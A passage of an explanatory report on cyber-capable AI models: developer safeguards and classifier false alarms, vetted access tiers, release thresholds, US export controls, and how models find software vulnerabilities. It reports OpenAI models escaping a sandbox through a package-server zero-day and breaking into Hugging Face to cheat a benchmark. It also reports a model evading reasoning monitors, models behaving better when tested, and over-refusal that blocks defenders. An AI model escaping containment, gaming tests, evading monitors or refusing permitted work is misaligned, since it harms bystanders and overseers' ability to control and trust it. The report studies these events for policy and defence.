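If the developer only logs the alarm, a wrongly flagged user will probably never notice, although the developer keeps a copy of their work. Logging alone also doesn't stop an attack when the alarm is correct. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all business traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, flagged or not. The company says it uses the data only for safety and records every time an employee looks at it. Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks told SC Media that regulated organisations need to know exactly what Anthropic retains before they use such models for sensitive work. Retention makes a missed attack less harmful, because investigators can search the stored traffic again when they learn of a new technique, or connect requests that looked harmless one at a time, though most of that evidence is gone after 30 days.

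When people review alarms, users lose some privacy and the developer spends a lot of time. At ten minutes each, the roughly 5,700 alarms in the hypothetical example of a million sessions would take 950 hours to review, and the 200 left after the second check would take 33 hours. Reviewers never see the attacks that the detector missed, and an attack it caught may be over before anyone reviews it.

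Passing a flagged request to a weaker model gives an honest user a worse answer instead of none. It also gives an attacker an answer, so the weaker model needs its own safeguards. In launch tests reported by SC Media, Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over its flagged requests. The tasks were mostly simple and Opus 4.8 is less capable at hacking, so the gap doesn't mean that it gives more dangerous help. If the detector misses a request, the attacker still gets the stronger model's full help.

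A block keeps an attacker from using either model, but it can stop an honest user from doing a task at all. In a security emergency, a mistaken refusal also harms other people because it gives the intruder more time. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that responders had been unable to use frontier models during a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

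Restricting or closing an account also prevents further attempts, which matters because persistent attackers eventually succeed. But closing an account by mistake cuts the user off from all their work with the model, and perhaps cuts off their colleagues too. In the invented example, more than half the sessions still flagged after the second check were innocent. If each came from a different account, closing all those accounts would shut out more honest customers than attackers. A developer should therefore require more than one alarm before closing an account. Closing accounts also doesn't stop attackers the detector misses, and those it catches can open new accounts unless the developer checks identities.

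### Fallbacks and complaints after Fable 5's launch

For Fable 5, Anthropic mostly responded to alerts by switching to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and notified the user each time. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

That average is weak evidence of how often the classifiers interrupted security professionals. If 3% of sessions involved security work, the classifiers could intervene in all of them and the average could still be below 5%. Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a session can include many requests. Long sessions are therefore more likely to be interrupted. Anthropic promoted Fable 5 especially for long tasks, where its lead over the company's other models was largest.

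Heloir Yan also notes that the automatic handover applied to Anthropic's own apps. An alarm there could lead to a weaker answer. Developers who used Fable 5 through the API (the interface for programs) got a refusal by default, which could halt their program if their code didn't handle it.

The complaints from IBM's Valentina Palmiotti and from Matt Suiche, described earlier, concerned very mild requests. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's policy lists studying logs after a break-in as benign, so some of those handovers were probably mistakes rather than deliberate caution. These were first impressions from a few people, and users are more likely to report a block than an uneventful session. But in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber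 defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across frontier models, not just one company's.

Anthropic also apologised for a set of safeguards that users couldn't see, which covered AI development rather than hacking. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because attackers can test them, while hidden ones can be narrower and raise very few false alarms. It concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off and switched to visible fallbacks. A notice lets honest users rephrase the request or complain, but attackers can also use it to learn which attempts failed.

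Anthropic acknowledged that its first major adjustment, a classifier added before Fable 5 returned in July, flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. False alarms fell sharply with later models, as described earlier. Even so, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published in October, describes the safeguards on its public models as blocking "most cyber work".

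That month, Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* warned that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and advised professionals whose work they blocked to apply for verification. Some people therefore need verified access to do this work reliably, even though Anthropic lists it as a benign use.

### One model in two forms

With trusted access, the developer knows who is asking before the conversation starts. For example, Mythos 5 was available only to approved users, with its cyber safeguards lifted. It cost the same as Fable 5, the public version of the same model.

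The first of these users came from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The project gave organisations that look after critical software time to fix flaws before similar models became widely available. About 200 organisations had access by June, according to SC Media. Anthropic added partners in batches and planned to expand the project further in consultation with the US government.

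The Cyber Verification Program, which also began in April, takes applications. At first it loosened safeguards only on Anthropic's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. A researcher writing in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon. In October, Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers. The details below come from the December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

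| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

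Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier. All three tiers include Mythos, so a volunteer maintainer with a paid plan can now apply to use a type of model that was limited to about 200 organisations in June. However, the safeguards on Mythos now depend on the user's tier.

The activities prohibited at every tier include extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops responding) and the mass destruction of data. In a September 2026 email to an applicant, Anthropic wrote that it would continue to block ransomware development regardless of a user's status. Permitted work by approved users can still trigger false alarms, and users can send the details to Anthropic for review.

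Claude Security, the scanning product described earlier, needs no such vetting because the customer never prompts Mythos. Each finding comes with the type of flaw and ratings for confidence and severity. Anthropic says a person has to approve every patch. Interactive work on the fix uses whichever models the customer already has. But the customer can't ask Mythos to pursue a hunch or test whether a suspicious line of code is exploitable, so a researcher who wants to do that needs direct access.

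### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026. Daybreak Blue provides the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to do specialised security work and to refuse fewer requests for it.

The two tiers remove different obstacles. A filter around the model can block a request, or the model itself can refuse it, and Blue removes only the filter. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often each model responded to advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login check.

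| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the usual filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters increased the share of requests answered by only half a percentage point, because the model itself refused nearly every request in the test. Blue could still be useful for the ordinary defensive work it is meant for, which the test left out. The test also didn't measure whether the answers worked.

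One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both forms of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. A tester might need such a program to show a client what an intruder could take, but criminals could use it to hijack a victim's online accounts.

According to OpenAI's post, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on some tasks, although Infosecurity Magazine reported that the cyber model beat OpenAI's other models at every task. Sol did better at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to the cyber model sometimes writing shorter reports. Sol also did best on a hard exploit-writing test under the standard limit of 300 turns. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue, and these results suggest they would lose little by doing so.

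OpenAI accepts individuals as well as organisations in both tiers, so an independent researcher who writes exploits can apply for the kind of access that Anthropic offers only to organisations.

Belonging to the top tier doesn't guarantee access to the newest model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November 2026 and said it would include the rest later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Shao (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the launch because it feared the model could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands.

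Both companies also let security firms use their models on customers' behalf. Under the Daybreak partner programme, OpenAI gives model access only to the approved partner, not to the partner's customers. Google takes part in Anthropic's arrangements as a Glasswing partner and as a cloud provider. Google's cloud customers can use the Cyber Verification Program on Google's Agent Platform if they turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

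### What vetting checks

An individual who applies to Anthropic for access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes the security work they do. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days.

Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and show a recent contract, report or client reference. Decisions are meant to take two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access.

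These checks are much better at establishing a user's identity than their authorisation to test a particular system. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this general promise doesn't show whether the owner of a particular server has agreed to a specific attack on it. OpenAI said in *Daybreak* (2026) that it would work with customers to add information identifying the systems they operate or protect. Safeguards could then check proposed targets against this information, which would catch some misuse by people who had passed every identity check.

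Some of the security requirements also depend on the applicant organisation's own attestation that it carries out background checks and controls the devices its testers use. Anthropic's software enforces other requirements by keeping access off until the account settings meet the rules.

### Who is left out

Anthropic's programme excludes free-plan users and limits individuals to the lowest tier. An independent researcher can get help confirming a flaw, but not developing an exploit that might convince a sceptical vendor that the flaw is serious. Registering a company helps only if it can produce the required evidence. A one-person firm with no accreditation or CVE credit would not qualify, because it can't employ two certified testers.

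A defender's location can also affect access. According to the October version of its help page, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The page lists no countries, so a defender in an affected country may not know in advance whether applying is worthwhile. When Mythos 5 returned after its suspension in June, a group of US organisations got access before Glasswing's foreign partners. By then, OpenAI had arranged trusted access with the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and with EU institutions.

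O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetting favours companies with money for compliance, while independent maintainers must handle a growing number of AI-discovered flaws without the same tools. This fits the newest models and the most permissive access, but it is too strong for the lower tiers, which are open to individuals. Maintainers also need time to apply and then to use the model. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year.

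Both companies offer such projects other help. *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) announces free, regular scans for open-source projects that ask for them. Anthropic has a separate $35 million fund of model credits for groups that help maintainers. OpenAI pays security researchers to work directly with maintainers, and more than 30 projects had signed up by June. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. For a small project, a scan with checked results may well be more useful than an account with looser safeguards.

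### Stolen and misused accounts

A thief who takes over a verified account, or a dishonest employee who already has one, could misuse its permissions. They could get help confirming vulnerabilities with Defense Access, and working exploits with a Red Team or Daybreak Red account. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber developed exploits for 948 known Linux flaws in OpenAI's tests.

*Openai daybreak security ai*, a news article about Daybreak's launch, reports that at least a few unauthorised parties got access to Mythos while Anthropic was sharing it only privately. The article gives little evidence about how they got in or what they did, but it shows that limiting access to a short list of approved users doesn't always keep others out.

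Both companies have tightened their login rules. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 2026. Until 15 December, Anthropic's Defense Access allows API keys (codes that programs use to log in) only if they expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. After that date, Defense Access will stop accepting API keys and will require a login method that resists phishing. Such a method protects less well against an intruder who controls the user's computer and can use an open session.

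On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, so an attacker can get it by breaking into any one user's account. The higher tiers are limited to named teams. If an organisation exceeds its limit in Anthropic's Console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it may remove organisations that serve outside customers without approval.

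Verified users are still monitored. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as giving specialists access without filters in exchange for closer surveillance, although every tier keeps some filters. By default, the programme requires data retention and human review of automated safety flags. OpenAI monitors Daybreak users and restricts them to approved uses.

Professional testers are harder to monitor than the public because almost everything an honest tester does looks like an attack, so an alarm for exploit writing is very weak evidence of misuse. A monitor would have to look for other signs, such as a target outside the agreed work or a sudden change in how someone uses the account. Finding those signs often requires stored records, but Anthropic lets organisations that are already exempt from data retention keep that exemption when they use the programme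 internally. These organisations get looser safeguards, and investigators have no stored conversations to search if an account is stolen. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control, but that option was not yet generally available in early December.

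## Deciding whether a cyber-capable model can be released

Detectors and vetting limit what people can do with a model after its release. In the United States, the developer has usually decided whether to release the model. The large developers publish frameworks that describe which abilities would require stronger safeguards. In June 2026, the US government showed that it could also force a developer to withdraw a model already on the market.

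### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model might become able to do. Once a model can do it, the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares the cyber thresholds of six member companies. The table paraphrases three companies' thresholds as of January 2026.

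| Company and level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal |
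| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, Cyber Operations | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits |

OpenAI's levels describe tasks that a tester can set for a model. Google DeepMind's level also requires an estimate of how much harm attackers would do with the model's help, which nobody can measure before release. The forum acknowledges that the computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and that the risk itself, which is what matters, is very hard to estimate. Most companies settled on measuring capabilities as a compromise.

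Most of the frameworks address models that let unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks and models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. They generally give little attention to skilled, well-funded groups, although the forum concedes that these may be able to do the most harm. Several thresholds depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful", which each company interprets for itself.

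Nearly every company treats discovering zero-day exploits as a major step. By the time the forum published its report, Claude Opus 4.6 had found hundreds of previously unknown flaws. But Anthropic's threshold refers to chains of exploits, and building a chain is much harder than finding a single bug.

The forum recommends combining several kinds of test, because one result is rarely enough to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. For example, a model may have seen the solutions to public hacking challenges during training. Simulated networks are more realistic, but they may have no defenders. Developers also run some tests before adding safeguards, to find out the most the model can do.

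A developer may release a model with dangerous abilities if it considers the safeguards good enough. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, yet it released the same model to the public as Fable 5, with classifiers as a safeguard. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch.

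Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its safeguards made the model's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. This standard is relative, so it loosens whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, below Critical. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the model found bugs in the browsers Chromium and Firefox and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not assemble a complete working attack by itself under the test conditions. OpenAI warned that its tests could not cover every way of using the model or combining it with other tools.

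In mid-July, a few weeks after that assessment, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI (2026) then traced the break-in to its own models, Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it had been testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit development. It had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers that protect the public version so it could measure the models' full ability.

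The environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software packages through an intermediary program called Artifactory. They found a zero-day in Artifactory and used it to escape the test environment. They then moved through OpenAI's research network, gaining permissions as they went, until they reached a machine with internet access.

The models inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the benchmark. Using stolen credentials and more zero-days, they found a way to run code on its servers and took test solutions from its production database. They also got into four accounts on other services, using one to relay traffic and another to store data. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team separately noticed the unusual activity.

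OpenAI says the models were trying to cheat on the test. It had asked them to pursue advanced exploits in the benchmark, and they extended the attack to a real company unrelated to the assignment.

The break-in makes the High rating look somewhat lenient. The models found new vulnerabilities and carried out a long attack on a real company without access to its source code, which resembles part of OpenAI's definition of Critical. However, OpenAI's account doesn't separate Sol's contribution from the stronger prototype's, so Sol might not have managed this alone.

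OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the break-in. But when a test requires those safeguards to be off, the test environment has to contain the model. In this case, a single flaw in a package server was enough to let the models out.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and tightened its network controls. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August.

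### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, before it had concluded that the model's cyber capabilities were Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

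Some of the strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and ordinary research tools. Astra could run up to 64 subagents (additional AI agents that work on parts of a task). The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

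After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's protections and ran code on the computer. The experts then found that their test version lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain higher permissions within 12 hours.

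Outside testing produced more mixed results. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI reports success against only two in its expert tests, so the Critical rating may be cautious. That seems sensible, because rating a model too high mostly causes delay and inconvenience, while rating it too low could give attackers abilities that the safeguards were not designed to withhold.

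OpenAI made the release decision itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on a confidential report about the safeguards, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders can read a summary of the report, but OpenAI withholds details that might help attackers.

In OpenAI's tests, the released version of Astra was much harder to misuse than Sol. On one set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI can also make Astra refuse most dual-use work for accounts it considers higher-risk.

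Cascades form another layer. A fast classifier screens every conversation, and in higher-risk uses a probe can pause an answer for a second check.

These safeguards also block defenders. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests in a test of creating proof-of-concept exploits, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of trusted access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of Daybreak organisations received the model first, with paying customers to follow within days.

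Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks that would get the model to do prohibited work without making it much less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, added defences against them, and continued testing.

OpenAI also monitors Astra for harmful actions that the user did not request, the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning and its actions, and can often pause the work. But it runs alongside the model, so the model may do damage before the monitor reacts.

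To test for a repeat of the break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. However, a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and OpenAI cautions that Astra's lack of failures here doesn't show that it would be reliable elsewhere. Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to try.

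### Early access for the US government

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a system for examining models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Outsiders therefore can't compare the government's threshold with the ones that companies publish.

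The order describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose partners who get early access so they can strengthen important systems. The public may have to wait considerably longer than 30 days, because the partners' access comes after the government's.

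Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the administration could lawfully have required licences only under an existing law or a new one from Congress. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department turned to export controls, an existing power.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the department cited national security. The ban also covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg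 Traurig called the ban the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers on the bug-finding technique described earlier. Weaker models could match the technique's results. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. It said the same standard would stop almost all new releases.

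Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, so it did not object to government control in general.

The government's stated concern was broader than one technique. In the notice withdrawing the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. In export control, diversion means that something reaches a user or a use that the rules don't allow. Officials could reasonably have worried that a bypass discovered so soon after launch pointed to more serious ones. The UK AI Security Institute had also developed a limited jailbreak within hours.

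Anthropic has the better argument about the Amazon technique itself, although the comparison with weaker models comes from its own tests. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an immediate withdrawal.

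The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier aimed at the reported technique. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It also began working with other companies on the jailbreak severity scale described earlier.

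### Licensing in practice

In the same month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but argued that it should not become the normal process, because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took the two cases as proof that approval was compulsory under a supposedly voluntary system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the withdrawal arbitrary because the government had acted only after the release and without clear rules.

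"Licensing" is almost literally correct for Anthropic's models. Lutnick's notice stated that exporting them no longer required a licence, so one had been required for 18 days. OpenAI received only a request, but refusing would have been risky because it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models. The evidence of licensing is weaker for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the model.

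In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration had reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner points out that this leaves open which models the framework covers and who may see it.

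It is also unclear whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. This affects safety testing as well as trade, since the UK institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. A licensing system would normally tell applicants what they must show and how to challenge a refusal. Without published rules, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats competing companies alike.

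The European Union relies more on written duties. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, signatories agree to assess specified risks, including cyberattacks, and to define in advance how much risk they would accept. They still make the initial decision to release these models, but they agree to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider each model safe enough to release, and to report serious incidents.

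## Finding vulnerabilities and confirming that they are real

The skills that make a model risky to release also make it useful for finding bugs before attackers do. Setting up the search is easy, but checking the results takes most of the effort because a model can produce far more reports than people can read.

### A simulated computer and ordinary tools

For the search that found more than 500 flaws, Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from real systems. They gave it the latest versions of open-source projects, standard command-line programs, and tools that human researchers use, such as fuzzers and debuggers. A debugger pauses a running program so the user can inspect its memory.

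Claude got no instructions on how to use these tools and had no custom harness, which is software that guides a model through a task. The results therefore reflect the model's general ability, and it would probably have found more with a good harness. An attacker with the same model could also work without a harness.

Claude could run the software it was studying as well as read it. When it suspected a bug, it could write an input that ought to trigger the bug and see whether the program crashed on it. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, call a reliable check of this kind a task verifier. In their experience, Claude works best with one, because it can keep revising a wrong guess until the check succeeds.

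### Three bugs that fuzzers had missed

Carlini and colleagues describe three of the bugs in detail. The first was in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. Claude tried fuzzing it and then analysed the code directly, but found nothing significant. It then read the project's change history and found a past change relevant to security.

A security fix shows what mistake the programmers made and where. Claude looked for other places that called the function involved in the fix, found one that still had the problem, and built a file that made Ghostscript crash. Security researchers call this kind of search variant analysis, and it works because programmers often make the same mistake in several places and then fix only the one that somebody reported. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities, used the same approach in 2024. It started from recent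 changes to the database software SQLite and found a memory error that fuzzing had missed.

Fuzzing and direct analysis failed again on OpenSC, the smart-card tool. This time Claude searched for functions that often cause trouble, such as `strcat`, which joins pieces of text without checking their length, and found the overflow described earlier.

Any programmer can search for `strcat` in seconds, but a call is safe if the surrounding code has already limited the length of the text. Finding the bug requires working out which calls an overlong text could reach, and the model could do that by reading the code.

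Fuzzers had rarely reached the vulnerable line in OpenSC because an input must meet many conditions first. Suppose a line runs only if five bytes of the input each have one particular value. A random input would meet all five conditions about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Coverage-guided fuzzers do better because they keep any input that reaches new code and make small changes to it, so they can often meet the conditions one at a time. This works only if meeting each condition reaches new code by itself.

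The bug in CGIF, the GIF library, is hard to find even with a coverage-guided fuzzer. GIF files are compressed with LZW, which builds a dictionary of the pixel sequences it has seen and writes a code in place of a sequence when it comes up again. In an image with 256 colours, each pixel takes 8 bits and each code takes 9 to 12, so a code saves space when it replaces several pixels but takes up more space than the original when it replaces only one.

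Most images contain enough repetition that compression saves much more space than it adds. But the dictionary has a fixed size, and when it is full the compressor adds a "clear" code to the output. Claude worked out that an image could fill the dictionary and trigger these codes, making the compressed data larger than the original. CGIF had not set aside enough memory for that, so the data ran past the end of the buffer.

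According to Carlini and colleagues, testers could run every line of CGIF and take every branch without triggering this bug. The bug depends on a specific sequence of operations, and a fuzzer guided only by whether it reaches new code gets no feedback as it approaches that sequence.

The researchers chose these examples to show what language models add, so the examples don't show how often each method succeeds. Fuzzing is still useful because it takes little effort, and Claude tried it first on both Ghostscript and OpenSC.

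### From a crash to a confirmed vulnerability

Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory corruption, because it is relatively easy to confirm. The hostname bug described earlier, in which a program copies a name into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length, can illustrate the steps:

1. Claude supplies a 200-character name, and the program crashes. If it crashes every time, other people can reproduce the result.
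2. A sanitizer stops the program at the write that goes past the end of the buffer and reports the line responsible.
3. A 300-character name may crash the program somewhere else. If the sanitizer reports the same line, the two crashes are almost certainly one bug, and the second is a duplicate.
4. The severity depends on who can choose the name. The bug is serious if anyone on the internet can. It hardly matters if only the computer's administrator can, because an administrator already controls the machine.
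5. A security researcher repeats the test and decides whether the severity rating makes sense.

In the Opus 4.6 work, Claude criticised its own findings, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. If it misunderstood how a program works, that mistake could affect both the finding and its ranking, so the human check was important. Anthropic's researchers also wrote the first patches by hand, and outside researchers joined them as the number of findings grew.

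Judging a bug's severity is harder than confirming that the bug exists. A real crash can be useless to an attacker, so Codex Security, an OpenAI tool that scans customers' code, checks whether the flawed code is reachable before it proposes a patch. Even experts may rate the same bug differently. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard on its bug-finding programme shows up to three severity ratings for each finding, one each from Claude, an outside security firm and the project's maintainer.

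### Bugs that don't crash anything

Besides memory errors, software can have logic errors, in which the program does something it shouldn't but doesn't crash or trigger a sanitizer report. For example, an online shop might let customers see other people's orders by typing a different order number into the web address.

Confirming this bug requires knowing that customers are supposed to see only their own orders. The same behaviour would be correct in a public archive. A model can often guess the intended rule from the code or the documentation, but sometimes only the maintainer knows it.

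GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, uses AI to audit code for errors of this kind. A researcher at GitHub Security Lab checks every report from these audits, according to *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026).

Automatic tests can catch some logic errors when there is something to compare the program with. In differential testing, a tester gives the same input to two programs meant to follow the same standard. If one accepts a security certificate and the other rejects it, at least one is probably wrong. Specification-based testing compares a program's behaviour with written rules. OpenAI reports that researchers in Patch the Planet, its programme for helping maintainers, built both kinds of test during a five-day sprint that also turned up hundreds of issues for review.

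These tests need a second program or a precise specification, and many projects have neither. Confirmation rates for memory errors are therefore a poor guide to how many of a model's reports of logic errors would be correct.

### Firefox

Anthropic worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to test the same model, Opus 4.6, on software that experts had already examined thoroughly. Ben Asher and colleagues first had the model try to reproduce old Firefox vulnerabilities in old versions of the code. It reproduced a high percentage of them, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had seen some of those bugs during training.

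They then had the model search the current version of the browser for new vulnerabilities, starting with the JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. Researchers can study the engine separately from the rest of the browser, and attackers can easily send code to it by getting someone to visit a page.

After 20 minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free error, in which a program frees a block of memory but keeps using it. An attacker may be able to put their own data in that block, which the program then uses as if it were its own. One Anthropic researcher confirmed the bug in a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox release, and then two more confirmed it. They then sent Mozilla a description of the bug and a patch that Claude had proposed.

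By the time Anthropic had submitted this bug, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla suggested that Anthropic send everything in bulk, without checking each crash or knowing whether it affected security. This moved much of the checking to Mozilla, which, unlike many open-source projects, has security staff to do it.

Claude scanned nearly 6,000 files of C++ code, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports to Mozilla. The reports included 22 vulnerabilities found over two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. That is equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in 2025.

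If each vulnerability had its own report, about one report in five described a vulnerability. Most of the others were probably real bugs with no known security impact, since Firefox 148 fixed most of the reported issues and Mozilla planned to fix the rest in later releases.

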